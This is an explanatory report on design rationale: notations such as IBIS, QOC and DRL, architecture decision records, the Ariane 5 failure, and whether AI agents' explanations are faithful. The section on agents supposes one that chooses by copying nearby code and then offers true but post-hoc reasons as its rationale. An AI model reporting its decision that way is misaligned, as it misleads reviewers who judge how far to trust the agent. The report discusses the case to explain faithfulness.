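# Design rationale: why engineers rarely record the reasons for their decisions, and whether AI agents' explanations can be relied on

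## What is design rationale, and who needs it?

Design rationale is the reasoning behind a design decision: the options the designers considered, their criteria and constraints, and the arguments that settled the matter. Engineers also use the term for a written record of that reasoning. *Rationale Management in Software Engineering* (Dutoit, McCall and colleagues, 2006) dates the start of systematic work on it to around 1970, in the design of buildings and cities. The design theorist Horst Rittel had devised a notation, IBIS, for laying out the arguments over a contested question, and software and mechanical engineers took up the idea in the 1980s.

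Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of design rationale. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025) notes that some authors include the problem, the alternative solutions and the arguments on each side, while others include only a solution and the arguments for and against it. Lee (1992), in *Design Rationale Management Research*, reports that the researcher Tom Gruber proposed a looser definition at a workshop that year, in which rationale is any explanation that answers a question about why an artifact is designed as it is. Lee liked this definition because it prompts further questions, such as who is asking, who answers and when.

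In an invented example, a web shop must remember which customers have logged in. It stores a record of each login, called a session, and looks it up whenever the customer opens a page. The team considers three places to keep sessions: the web server's memory, the shop's existing database, and a separate cache, which is a service for fetching small pieces of data quickly. A lookup takes 0.1 milliseconds in server memory, 4 in the database and 1 in the cache, all within the limit of 5. Sessions must also survive a restart, which rules out server memory because it empties when the server stops. The cache would cost 60 dollars a month and be one more service to run, so the team chooses the database.

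The decision is the choice of database, and its rationale includes the time limit, the restart requirement, the two rejected options and the price of the cache.

### What the finished design leaves out

A programmer who opens the shop's code a year later will find a function that writes sessions to a database table. The programmer cannot learn from the function alone that the team considered a cache, or that anyone had set a limit of 5 milliseconds. According to *Design Rationale*, a research group's page at MIT CSAIL, design work typically produces a description of the artifact and little or nothing about why it takes that form or what the designers rejected.

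Even good specifications have the same gap. In one sample requirement from NASA's *Technical Requirements Definition*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, the controller that steers a vehicle by swivelling its engine must swivel it by a maximum of 9 degrees, give or take 0.1. An engineer can build and test to that requirement without knowing why the figure is 9. NASA therefore wants a rationale for each requirement, covering the reason for it, any assumptions (for example, that a technology programme will succeed), how it relates to the way people will operate the product, and the constraints that earlier decisions impose. According to the handbook, the reason is often not obvious and may be lost unless the author records it while writing the requirement.

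In *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits*, Al Safwan and Servant (2019) asked 20 developers to break down the rationale of a commit, a single recorded change to a program's code, and arrived at 15 components. Version control, the software that stores successive versions of the code, automatically saves a few of these, including who made the change, where, and what it altered. Somebody has to write down most of the others.

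Their worked example is a change that sorts a shop's products by price. A reader of the code can see that the developer used the heap sort algorithm, but not that the program had to run on devices with little memory, or that the developer rejected bucket sort because it requires knowing the highest price in advance. Alternatives, constraints, the reason for the final selection and the maturity of the code were among the components that developers reported recording least often. This finding rests on the recollections of 20 interviewees and 24 respondents to a follow-up survey, recruited largely through referrals and mailing lists, so it is better evidence for the rough order of the components than for exact frequencies. Three of the interviewees removed alternatives from the list of components, and one of them objected that nobody actually implements an alternative.

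The assumptions behind a design can stop being true without anyone noticing, because the code goes on working. *Rationale* (1998), a draft textbook chapter, uses the two-digit year as its example. In the 1960s and 1970s memory was expensive, so programmers stored years as two digits, such as 98 for 1998, and assumed that their software would be in use for only a few years. Memory became cheap, but by then the two-digit year was standard practice, and new systems had to remain compatible with old ones. In 2001, such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1949 by subtracting 49 from 01, and return minus 48. Forgotten reasons explain only part of this history, because the need for compatibility would have constrained programmers even if they had remembered the reasons. The chapter's argument for keeping rationale is only that a written link between a decision and its starting assumptions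 allows a team to reopen the decision when an assumption fails.

### Who needs the reasons

Lee lists the possible audiences for design rationale as designers working on the original design, designers who later revise it, maintainers, trouble-shooters and trainees. Their needs differ. For example, someone in the middle of a design has to keep track of which decisions depend on which others, while someone redesigning a product wants to find past decisions with similar requirements.

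Maintainers, who repair and extend a system after its release, need to know what they can safely change. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) surveyed Microsoft developers for *Maintaining Mental Models*, and 66% called understanding the rationale behind a piece of code a serious problem, more than for any other problem on the list. When asked what made it hard, 73% agreed that it takes a lot of effort to find out whether code was only a temporary workaround. In the web shop, a maintainer who notices the 4-millisecond lookups might move sessions into server memory to speed up the site, and the next restart would log out every customer. According to Dutoit and colleagues, a feature that looks wrong to a new designer is often what remained after all the intuitive approaches had failed, and without a record the team may have to repeat those failures.

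Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), which proposed keeping short decision records alongside the code, argues that a newcomer who does not understand a past decision can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. Either may turn out well, but a team that accepts too many decisions without understanding them becomes afraid to change anything. LaToza and colleagues found that newcomers were much more likely than established team members to read a team's design documents, and that teams often assigned newcomers a mentor to answer questions about the code.

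Reviewers examine a change before the team accepts it. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, studied the practice at Microsoft and found that reviews turned up fewer defects than people expected, and that understanding the code and the change was the key task. Rationale gives a reviewer something to dispute. Someone who sees only the database code has no reason to ask whether 5 milliseconds is the right limit, or whether 60 dollars a month is really too much for a shop of this size.

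Designers of the next version inherit decisions based on conditions that may have changed. If the shop grows until database lookups take longer than 5 milliseconds, the reason for choosing the database no longer applies, and only someone who knows the limit will notice.

The first Ariane 5 rocket is a far more expensive example. On 4 June 1996 it veered off its path and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movements, whose software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One part of that software, an alignment function, kept running after lift-off. On earlier rockets, this let the launch team restart the countdown after a late hold without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane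 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need it, but the engineers kept it for commonality, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

The software also converted numbers from one format to another, and an analysis had found seven variables for which the conversion could fail. The engineers protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a maximum workload target of 80% and because they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. They were wrong about one of the three, and its conversion failed in flight and stopped the computer. The board found no reference in the source code to the reasons for this decision, and it concluded that the large amount of documentation had in effect, though unintentionally, hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

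The missing note was only part of the problem. There were reasons for the decision, and project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to it. A clearer record would have helped only if someone had compared it with Ariane 5's flight path, and the partners had also agreed to leave the trajectory data out of the unit's specification. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, recommends identifying every implicit assumption in the code and its justification documents about the values the equipment supplies, and checking each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

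### Trace, justification and faithful explanation

The usual definitions of rationale combine two ideas, the justification for a decision and the reasoning that led to it. Dutoit and colleagues define rationale first as the justification and, two pages later, as the reasoning. WPI's *What is Design Rationale?*, a teaching slide, lists the reasons behind a decision and the justification for it as separate items. A developer whom Al Safwan and Servant interviewed insisted on the difference and rejected "validation" as a component of rationale because it "answers why the code is correct, not the rationale". The inventors of QOC, a notation that assesses options against stated criteria, made a related distinction, saying that QOC sets out the logical argument for a design whereas the IBIS notation only keeps a history of the discussion. Dutoit and colleagues dispute this because designers have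 used IBIS in both ways.

The matter is more pressing with AI agents than with human designers, where a reader can often let it rest or ask the designer in person. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor or a terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Chain of thought is the text a model writes as it works towards an answer or an action. An agent with the session-storage task might read the shop's code, time a few lookups, edit a file and finish with a fluent paragraph of reasons, which takes almost no time to produce.

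An agent's trace is the stored sequence of its messages, tool calls and tool results. It shows what the agent did, such as whether it opened the database settings or ever timed a lookup. A justification is an argument that the choice is a good one, whether or not that argument led to the choice. A reviewer can test a justification without knowing anything about the agent, by checking that a database lookup takes 4 milliseconds and that the cache costs 60 dollars. A faithful explanation correctly reports what led to the choice. If the trace includes the chain of thought, it proves that the model wrote those words at that point in the task, but not that they are a faithful explanation.

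Suppose the team had left the session decision to an agent, which picked the database only because the first file it opened already contained code for writing to one. It didn't time any lookups or consider a cache. When a reviewer asks for the reasons, the agent writes that the database keeps lookups under 5 milliseconds, preserves sessions through a restart and saves 60 dollars a month. These reasons are true and justify the choice, but they played no part in it. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) gives a similar example from image recognition, where whiskers and a tail are sensible grounds for labelling a picture "cat", but the model may have relied on unrelated texture patterns.

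Research on language models has standard terms for part of this. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A plausible explanation is not necessarily a sound justification, since a convincing argument can contain false statements. A definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), comes closest to the problem of design rationale. It warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer, because the correct argument exists independently of how the model decided.

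How much the difference matters depends on what the reader wants to do with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and argues that people who ask an AI system for an explanation want to understand how it reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision is correct, even when it is. This claim fits the judge better than a design reviewer, who often has good reason to want a persuasive case; Lee already counted justifying decisions among the benefits of recorded rationale.

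If the shop's reviewer only has to decide whether sessions should go into the database, a sound justification is enough. To judge how far to trust the agent with the next decision, the reviewer also needs to know how the agent actually made this one. An agent that had compared lookup times would have rejected the database if lookups had taken longer than 5 milliseconds, while one that had copied the nearest code would have chosen it anyway. The written reasons are the same in both cases, and the reviewer cannot look inside the model to find out how it chose. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers test whether explanations are faithful to it through indirect measures, each with its own assumptions.

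## How do IBIS and QOC set out the reasons for a design?

IBIS and QOC are notations for writing rationale as short statements joined by labelled links. IBIS (Issue-Based Information System) lays out the questions that came up in a debate, the answers people proposed, and their arguments for and against each answer. QOC (Questions, Options and Criteria) lays out the possible designs and how well each meets the designers' criteria.

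### Why Rittel wanted a record of the debate

Rittel developed IBIS with government planning in mind. According to the abstract of an early account, Kunz and Rittel's *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970; abstract on CogNexus Institute's *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*), IBIS was meant to support the coordination and planning of political decisions. Government agencies were already trying out three manually operated versions.

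The notation reflected a view of planning problems, which Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber called "wicked". They presented the idea in a talk in Boston in December 1969 and later revised the text as *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1972). With a tame problem, people can state exactly what they want before they start and agree on whether they have got it. A wicked problem has no definitive statement and no criterion for when the work is finished. Its solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and the people entitled to judge them have different interests and values.

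Stahl's *Rittel*, a section of a dissertation on computer support for design, gives the example of a moon habitat for four astronauts staying 45 days. The brief mentions long stays, a mixed and international crew, and some scientific work, but not privacy. The design team may still decide that privacy is the main problem and start by keeping the astronauts out of each other's sight. Then someone brings up the noise of flushing toilets and snoring neighbours, and the member responsible for medical emergencies wants somewhere for an injured astronaut to recover. The team discovers these requirements only by talking about possible habitats.

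Rittel concluded that no program could calculate the best design. Before it ran, its programmers would have to supply every judgement about what ought to be the case. That would require thinking through all the solutions, which would make the program unnecessary. He instead described planning as an argument in which the participants gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution. Computers could help them keep track of that argument without making the judgements for them, much as glasses help a person see.

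This reasoning fits housing policy better than it fits much of software engineering. In the web shop, a developer can time a database lookup, and nobody disputes that a server loses the data in its memory when it stops. But it is a matter of judgement whether faster pages are worth 60 dollars a month and another service to maintain, and the developer who would maintain the service may disagree with the manager who pays for it.

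### Issues, positions and arguments

In IBIS, an issue is a question that people deliberate, a position is a proposed answer to it, and an argument is a statement for or against a position. People resolve an issue by choosing which positions to accept and which to reject. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991) write in *Making Argumentation Serve Design* that the original version also had links between issues. A link could show that one issue was more general than another, was similar to it, replaced it, or followed it in time or logic. Users drew the whole network as an issue map.

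Keeping such a network on paper took so much clerical work that Rittel soon proposed computer support. The best-known tool is gIBIS (graphical IBIS), which Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman of MCC, an American research consortium, described in 1988. It is a hypertext system, in which the reader follows links between separate pieces of text called nodes.

Stumpf (1997), in *Argumentation-based Design Rationale*, lists the types of node as issues, positions, arguments and a catch-all called "other", which can hold anything else, such as program code. Nine types of link can join them:

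| Link | What it joins |
|---|---|
| responds-to | a position to an issue |
| supports, objects-to | an argument to a position |
| generalises, specialises | two nodes of the same type |
| questions, is-suggested-by | an issue and any other node |
| replaces | one issue to another |
| other | any node to an "other" node |

Under these rules, an argument cannot object to another argument. Suppose a developer answers the complaint about the cache's price by saying that the shop earns 60 dollars every few minutes. That reply has to go into the map as a point in favour of the cache, so a later reader will not see which complaint it answered. However, accounts of gIBIS differ on this rule, and *Decision Representation Language (DRL) and Its Support Environment* (Lee, 1989) gives an example in which one argument objects to another.

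gIBIS showed the map in one window and an index of the nodes in another, and users could open a node to read its contents. Its menus offered only the links that the rules allowed, so users had to give each node a type and connect it to something as they created it. They could not write down an answer first and work out later which issue it belonged to. To save space, they could fold an issue and its positions and arguments into a single item, but this hid its links to the rest of the map. gIBIS did not help users evaluate the positions, and Stumpf calls it little more than a bulletin board.

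*Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking* (Conklin, Selvin and colleagues, 2003) describes two later tools built on IBIS: QuestMap, a commercial product of the early 1990s, and its successor, Compendium. In a Compendium meeting, a trained facilitator maps the discussion on a projected screen while the group talks, so the participants do not have to learn the notation.

### The session decision in IBIS

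The web shop's discussion about where to keep sessions might produce this record:

- Issue: Where should the shop keep sessions?
  - Position: In the web server's memory.
    - Supports: A lookup takes 0.1 milliseconds.
    - Objects to: A restart empties the memory and logs out every customer.
  - Position: In the existing database.
    - Supports: A lookup takes 4 milliseconds, within the limit of 5.
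    - Supports: Sessions survive a restart.
    - Supports: The shop already runs the database and pays for it.
  - Position: In a separate cache.
    - Supports: A lookup takes 1 millisecond.
    - Objects to: The cache costs 60 dollars a month.
    - Objects to: The team would have one more service to run.
  - Resolution: In the existing database.
- Issue, suggested by the database position: When should the shop delete expired sessions?
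  - Position: In a job that runs every night.
    - Supports: No customer has to wait for it.
  - Position: Whenever a customer logs in.
    - Objects to: It makes logging in slower.

A maintainer who finds this record a year later learns that the team considered a cache and why it decided against one. The record also includes the measurements, because an argument can contain whatever its author chose to write. The second issue has no resolution, so the maintainer can see that the team left it open.

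The record is incomplete because the debate was. Nobody said whether sessions in the cache would survive a restart, and nothing in the map shows that this is missing. The limit of 5 milliseconds appears only in an argument for the database, with no sign of who set it or why. The line marked "Resolution" is also open to question. Fischer and colleagues treat resolution as part of the method, but none of the nine links in gIBIS expresses it, and Stumpf objects that IBIS has no definitive way to show that people have agreed.

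Maps of real designs quickly become untidy. The software engineer Fred Brooks began building a beach house in 1974 and wrote down the reasons for its features. Stumpf later put one of the decisions into several notations. The IBIS version starts from the issue of how to exploit the sea breeze. A narrower issue, how to keep the house open to the breeze, leads to the choice of casement windows, which swing outwards on hinges. This part of the map suggests further issues about salt spray, the variable strength of the wind and the corrosion of the windows' steel fittings. The map covers some of these only partly, and a reader has to work out how they affect the choice of window. Stumpf worked from Brooks's finished account, so the exercise shows how IBIS arranges reasons already written down, not how well it works during a discussion.

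### McCall's hierarchy of issues

Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, thought IBIS lacked two things designers need. The answer to one question often depends on the answer to another, but IBIS had no link to record this. It also left out questions that nobody argues about, even though their answers can determine the answers to disputed questions. McCall's alternative was the Procedural Hierarchy of Issues (PHI).

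In PHI every design question counts as an issue, whether or not anyone deliberates it. McCall dropped Rittel's links between issues and put a single relation in their place:

- "A serves B" means that the answer to question A affects the answer to question B.
- "A is a subissue of B" means that A serves B and that B came up first.

A PHI map has one root, an issue that stands for the whole project, which for a kitchen might be "What should be the design of this kitchen?" The questions of which components the kitchen needs and where to put them come below it, and the positions of the sink, the stove and the windows are further down. The map also includes the size of the family, which nobody would debate but which affects what the kitchen needs. The map looks like a tree, except that two issues can share a subissue. Fischer and colleagues contrast this with an IBIS map of the same kitchen,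 in which the links show, for example, that one question came after another or resembles it. A designer who moves a wall cannot tell from such links which other decisions to revisit.

In the web shop, the question "How long may a lookup take?" has the answer "5 milliseconds". In the original IBIS, this question would not be an issue if no one argued about it. In PHI, it is an issue that serves the question of where to keep sessions. It is also a subissue if the team raised it while discussing storage, but not if the company had set the limit for all its pages a year earlier. Either way, if the company lowers the limit to 3 milliseconds, the team can follow the link to the storage decision, where the database no longer qualifies.

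Without "replaces" and the links for order in time, a PHI map cannot show that the team began with one question and later replaced it with a better one. PHI also left the criteria inside the arguments, as IBIS did. After comparing recordings of a student designer at work with PHI's structures, McCall wanted a more explicit way to represent criteria.

### Questions, options and criteria

Allan MacLean, Richard Young, Victoria Bellotti and Thomas Moran made criteria a basic element of QOC, which they set out in 1991. According to *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, AcaWiki's summary of their paper, a question identifies a key respect in which the design could vary, options are possible answers to it, and criteria are the grounds for choosing between them. An assessment links an option to a criterion, with a solid line if the option does well on it and a dashed line if it does badly. Designers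 can support an assessment with an argument that refers to data, an established theory or a theory of their own.

An option can raise a further question. In Stumpf's QOC version of the beach house, one option for taking advantage of the sea breeze is to keep the house open to it. This raises the question of how to keep the house open, and one option is to use casement windows. By following such chains, a designer moves from broad choices to detailed ones.

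QOC's inventors call the whole structure a design space, meaning the range of designs that different answers to the questions could produce. They claim that QOC describes this space, not the history of the discussion. A QOC diagram can include an option that no one mentioned at the time, or a criterion the designers recognised only afterwards. It omits false starts and the order in which people spoke. Taking notes is therefore not enough to produce the diagram, and the designers have to construct it alongside the product as a second piece of work.

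AcaWiki reports that QOC's inventors saw it as a way to condense a history recorded in IBIS. They expected arguments written down during a discussion to be less coherent and less concise than criteria chosen on reflection. The two notations therefore seem less like rivals, since a team could keep an IBIS map during its meetings and draw up a QOC diagram from it afterwards. Dutoit and colleagues object that designers have used IBIS for logical argument as well as for history, but this matters less if a team can use both notations. A tidied IBIS map may contain much the same reasoning as a QOC diagram, but the designers will have had to supply the criteria themselves.

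The best-known test case for QOC was a cash machine. Two professional designers thought aloud as they analysed a "fast" automated teller machine, compared it with a standard one and suggested alternatives where they saw fit. According to Stumpf, QOC's inventors found that designers did not re-evaluate the design space when their criteria changed, which is surprising if they were exploring it. Stumpf suspects that the task was partly responsible, because having an existing machine to criticise led the designers to solve a given problem rather than ask whether it was the right one. They may also have reconsidered options without saying so aloud.

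### The session decision in QOC

For the web shop, the question is again where to keep sessions, and the options are server memory, the database and the cache. The team now has to name its criteria. It might choose fast lookups, sessions that survive a restart, and low running costs, which include both the monthly bill and the work of looking after a service. A table can show the same assessments as a diagram, with a plus for each solid line and a minus for each dashed one:

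| Option | Fast lookups | Sessions survive a restart | Low running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server memory | + | − | + |
| Database | − | + | + |
| Cache | + | + | − |

The database option then raises the question of when to delete expired sessions. The options are a nightly job and deletion at login. The nightly job does well on the criterion of quick logins, while deletion at login does badly.

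Filling in the table makes the team consider what happens to the cache in a restart, which the IBIS debate did not cover. The cache is a separate service, so restarting the web server does not clear it. But the table leaves out the lookup times, 1 millisecond in the cache and 4 in the database, unless someone attaches them as an argument. It also doesn't show whether the team favoured the cache until somebody looked up the price. A newcomer comparing the options would probably prefer the table, but someone asking why the team changed its mind would need the IBIS map.

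The table does not show which option to choose. Each has two pluses and a minus, so counting gives a three-way tie. If the team splits the last criterion into "no extra monthly bill" and "no extra service to run", server memory and the database have three pluses each and the cache has two. Only the wording of the criteria has changed. Server memory still ties for first place, even though it would log out every customer at each restart.

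A count treats all criteria as equally important. Suppose the team gives speed a weight of 1, surviving a restart a weight of 3 and low running costs a weight of 2. For each option it adds the weights of the pluses and subtracts the weights of the minuses:

- Server memory: 1 − 3 + 2 = 0
- Database: −1 + 3 + 2 = 4
- Cache: 1 + 3 − 2 = 2

Each option has exactly one minus, so the winner is the option whose minus falls on the least important criterion. The database wins because this shop considers extra speed less important than either surviving a restart or saving money, a judgement that the pluses and minuses alone do not show.

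Weights can mislead as well. If the team gave surviving a restart the lowest weight of the three, server memory would rank first. That ranking would be wrong because surviving a restart is a requirement, and speed can't make up for failing it. The team has to rule out server memory before adding up the scores.

If the team replaces the criterion "fast lookups" with "a lookup takes no more than 5 milliseconds", all three options get a plus, and the database has no minuses left. It is then at least as good as the others on every criterion, so the team can choose it without weighting the criteria. This works only because, under the limit, a 1-millisecond lookup counts as no better than a 4-millisecond one. A reviewer who disagrees with the choice should therefore start by examining the limit.

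The inventors intended designers to make the decision themselves, not read it off the diagram. According to Stumpf, QOC gives designers a basis for discussing trade-offs rather than producing a choice by adding up assessments. Stumpf also points out that the assessments are hard to interpret later if the reader does not know which criteria the designers cared about most. An assessment may also depend on other questions. For example, if the shop is going to buy a cache anyway to speed up its product pages, using it for sessions as well adds almost nothing to the running costs.

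### Goals, and claims about claims

Jintae Lee's Decision Representation Language (DRL) can record the weights. Its main elements are alternatives (the options), goals (conditions that the ideal option would satisfy) and claims. Each goal can have a level of importance. An alternative's overall evaluation depends on how far it satisfies each goal, with the more important goals counting for more.

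Lee's main criticism of gIBIS was that it left goals implicit. In Lee's example, a team is choosing a programming language, and gIBIS lets someone object that Lisp is inefficient without saying what the efficiency is for. The goal might be to shorten development time or to make the finished program run faster. If the team later decides that a goal doesn't matter, perhaps because the current version is only a prototype, it can't easily find the arguments that relied on that goal. DRL links every such argument to a named goal.

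DRL also treats each link as a claim that people can dispute. When somebody adds the cache as an alternative, the system automatically creates a claim for each goal that the cache helps to achieve it, and marks the claim as unevaluated. The missing point about restarts would therefore show up in DRL, as it does in a QOC table. The statement "The cache costs 60 dollars a month" would count against the claim that the cache helps to keep running costs low.

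Reviewers can disagree with this reasoning in three places. One may have found a cheaper supplier and dispute the price. Another may accept the price but deny that it counts against the cache, since 60 dollars is a tiny part of the shop's budget. A third may deny that low running costs should be a goal of this decision. In DRL each objection attaches to a different claim, but in gIBIS, at least under the rules that Stumpf gives, all three would have to appear as arguments for the cache.

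Lee chose not to distinguish facts from opinions in the notation because people often turn out to be wrong about what they took for facts. Each claim has a degree of plausibility, which other claims can raise or lower. Lee left open how to combine these degrees. The standard mathematical methods rest on assumptions that are unlikely to hold in a real decision, such as that the pieces of evidence are independent. If no better method turned up, Lee was content for people to work through the claims and judge the plausibility of each for themselves.

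Lee and Lai, in *What's in Design Rationale?*, call DRL the most expressive of the existing notations, although they were judging their own language by their own framework. Stumpf considers DRL seriously flawed because it has no negative link between an alternative and a goal. A user can deny that the cache helps to keep costs low, but that is weaker than saying that it raises them. Lee's version records how far an alternative satisfies a goal, which helps to rank the alternatives, but a low score can mean either that the alternative does nothing for the goal or that it does harm.

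The extra detail also makes DRL hard to use without software. *Sibyl* (Lee, 1990) describes a tool for representing groups' decisions in DRL. Stumpf explains that the tool can display a matrix comparing the alternatives, and that the effects of a changed goal can spread through the network automatically.

In the beach house, low maintenance began as a minor consideration and became a major one when the steel window fittings proved likely to corrode. Stumpf doubts that a designer needs an automatic recalculation at that point, and would rather show the designer the competing points of view. DRL supports this with a feature called a viewpoint, which lets users keep and compare several versions of a decision with different weights. In the web shop, raising the weight of speed from 1 to 3 moves the cache into first place, with a score of 4 against 2 for each of the others. The developers can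 then compare the two versions and discuss how much speed matters to the shop.

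## How do architecture decision records work, and who keeps them?

An architecture decision record (ADR) is a short document, usually kept with the code, that states one significant decision, its context and its consequences. A team can write one in any text editor, in ordinary prose under a few headings, without learning a notation. An IBIS map or a QOC diagram, by contrast, joins many questions in one network.

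### From maps of arguments to lists of decisions

A software system's architecture consists of its basic structural choices, such as how to divide it into parts and how the parts communicate. Architects traditionally documented the parts and their connections. In 2005 Anton Jansen and Jan Bosch proposed treating an architecture as a set of design decisions instead. In their model, according to *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), each decision is an item in its own right and can depend on other decisions.

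Nogueira, Silva and Conte (2026), in *One Size Fits All?*, credit Jansen and Bosch with the term "knowledge vaporization" for the loss of knowledge that exists only in architects' heads. When this happens, people break design rules they have never heard of, keep obsolete decisions in force and find it harder to reuse parts of the system. Decisions that exclude a technology or a pattern, which Philippe Kruchten's 2004 classification calls bans, are especially easy to lose. In the web shop, "no sessions in server memory" is a ban, and a diagram of the finished system would not show it.

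Jeff Tyree and Art Akerman of the bank Capital One also published a template for recording decisions in 2005. According to software architect Olaf Zimmermann's post *Architectural Decisions* (ozimmer.ch, 2020), they were inspired by an IBM reference architecture that came with decision records already filled in. Their template has explicit fields for the rationale, assumptions and consequences, and a typical record is one or two pages long. Zimmermann had designed an even more detailed format for a doctoral project, and found that keeping full records up to date across several projects took too much work.

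Van Heesch, Avgeriou and Hilliard note that the international standard for describing architectures, ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010, also added decisions in its 2011 edition. The standard recommends that architects record the rationale for their decisions, and it advises which ones to record. The rationale can include the basis for the decision, the alternatives and trade-offs considered, the possible consequences, and references to further information. These items are optional, so an architect may leave out the alternatives.

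### Nygard's five fields

Michael Nygard named architecture decision records in a 2011 post for Cognitect, which made the case for a lightweight document centred on the decision itself. He argued that nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date, whereas small ones have at least a chance. Decision logs existed before his post, as *Architecture Decision Record*, a page on Martin Fowler's website, points out.

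Nygard's template has five fields:

- Title: a number and a short noun phrase, such as "ADR 9: LDAP for Multitenant Integration".
- Context: the technical, political, social and project conditions that bear on the decision, including any that pull in different directions. The author describes them as neutral facts.
- Decision: the team's response to those conditions, in full sentences that begin "We will".
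- Status: whether the decision is in force.
- Consequences: everything that follows from the decision, including the drawbacks and the neutral effects.

The context section uses neutral language to keep the facts the team knew separate from its judgements about them. In the web shop example, "The cache costs 60 dollars a month" belongs in the context, but "The cache is too expensive" is a judgement and belongs with the decision. A reader can then accept the price and still dispute the judgement.

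A record's status is "proposed" until the project's stakeholders agree to the decision, and then "accepted". If a later record changes or reverses the decision, the team marks the old one "deprecated" or "superseded" and adds a reference to its replacement. Nygard does not explain how "deprecated" differs from "superseded".

The team does not delete or rewrite the old record, because it is still useful to know what the decision once was. The team numbers records consecutively and never reuses a number, so a code comment that mentions ADR 7 always refers to the same decision. Nygard wanted each record to be one or two pages long and to read like a conversation with a future developer.

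The post offers little evidence for the format. Between August and November 2011, six to ten developers worked on Cognitect projects that used it, and all told the company they appreciated the context it gave them.

Nygard reserved ADRs for decisions that affect a system's structure, dependencies, interfaces, qualities such as speed, or construction techniques. *Lore* (2026), which proposes storing reasons in commit messages instead, objects that developers make many more decisions at a lower level, such as how a function handles errors, and that teams lose these most often. It also objects that separate files go out of date as the code changes. The first objection fairly describes the format's limits. The second applies mainly when nobody writes a new record to replace the old one, since a superseded ADR is supposed to describe the past.

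*Record Sufficiency* (2026) finds that IBIS, QOC and ADRs all lack a place to record which authority or rule settled a decision and how to challenge it. A small team that can reopen its own decisions may not need either. On a project like Ariane 5, where partners at several contractual levels agreed to leave variables unprotected, a later engineer would need to know who could change that decision.

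### What the templates require about rejected options

Nygard's template has no field for rejected options. An author can describe them in the context field, but a record with all five fields filled in correctly may still mention only the chosen option. IBIS and QOC both give rejected options as much space as the chosen one. Nygard's shorter format therefore saves effort partly by not requiring authors to record the rejected options, which maintainers and reviewers need to know about.

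Zimmermann's Y-statement restores their names in a single sentence. Some of Zimmermann's sponsors at IBM were senior managers who did not want to read long documents, and one asked for each decision to fit on a presentation slide. The sentence has six parts: the context, the requirement the team faced, the option it "decided for", the options it "neglected", the benefits it wanted and the drawbacks it accepted. ozimmer.ch happens to use session storage in a web shop as its example. For the shop in this report's running example, with different requirements, the sentence might be:

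> In the context of the web shop, facing the need to find a session within 5 milliseconds and keep it through a restart, we decided for the existing database and neglected server memory and a separate cache, to achieve reliable logins without a new monthly bill, accepting that each lookup takes 4 milliseconds.

The sentence names both rejected options but has no place to say why each was rejected. A reader can guess that the cache was rejected because of the bill and server memory because of the restart, but guessing would be much harder with five or six options.

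MADR, a template that dates from 2017, originally stood for Markdown Architectural Decision Records. Markdown is a simple way of formatting plain text. The project's repository, *Markdown Architectural Decision Records*, offers a full template and a minimal one with only the mandatory sections. JabRef's *MADR Template* reproduces an older version, in which even the minimal form includes the options considered, the chosen option and a justification. The full form adds the advantages and disadvantages of each option. An example on the project's website, *Markdown Any Decision Records*, follows the minimal pattern. It lists three ways of writing software tests and explains in a single sentence why two were rejected.

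| Template | Rejected options | Reasons for rejecting them |
|---|---|---|
| Nygard | No field | No field |
| Y-statement | Names | No separate part |
| MADR, minimal | Names | Only as part of the justification for the winner |
| MADR, full | Names | Optional advantages and disadvantages for each |

*The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (Zimmermann, writing as ZIO, 2022) warns against listing pseudo-alternatives and against comparing unlike things, such as a technology with a product. It recommends listing options that can solve the problem in its context. Applied strictly, this advice would remove server memory from the shop's list, because sessions stored there are lost in a restart. But server memory is the fastest option and the one a future maintainer is most likely to try, so the team has good reason to list it and explain why it fails.

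MADR also allows the status "rejected", so a team can keep the full text of a proposal it turned down. Its optional fields include who made the decision, who was consulted, when to revisit the decision, and how to confirm that the code follows it. Listing the deciders partly addresses the complaint in *Record Sufficiency*, but it does not show what gave them the authority to decide.

Nogueira and colleagues compared templates by experiment. Two of them first scored five templates out of 1. MADR scored 0.900, Nygard's template 0.868, the Y-statement 0.779, Tyree and Akerman's template 0.761, and arc42, a much longer format for documenting a whole architecture, 0.370. Then 33 software engineering students each documented two decisions a week apart, using MADR for one and Nygard's template for the other. This time Nygard's did better, with a median of about 0.8 against 0.7 for MADR.

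The score combined the time students took, how often they consulted the instructions, how objective they found the template, whether they would recommend it, and whether they could identify its main fields. A shorter template has a built-in advantage on time because there is less to fill in. The experiment did not test whether a later reader could understand the decision or change it safely. Some students commented that MADR explained the reasons better, and one found the extra information cluttered. The result therefore supports Nygard's template as the easier one to fill in, which matters if engineers would otherwise write no record.

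### The session decision, and the record that replaces it

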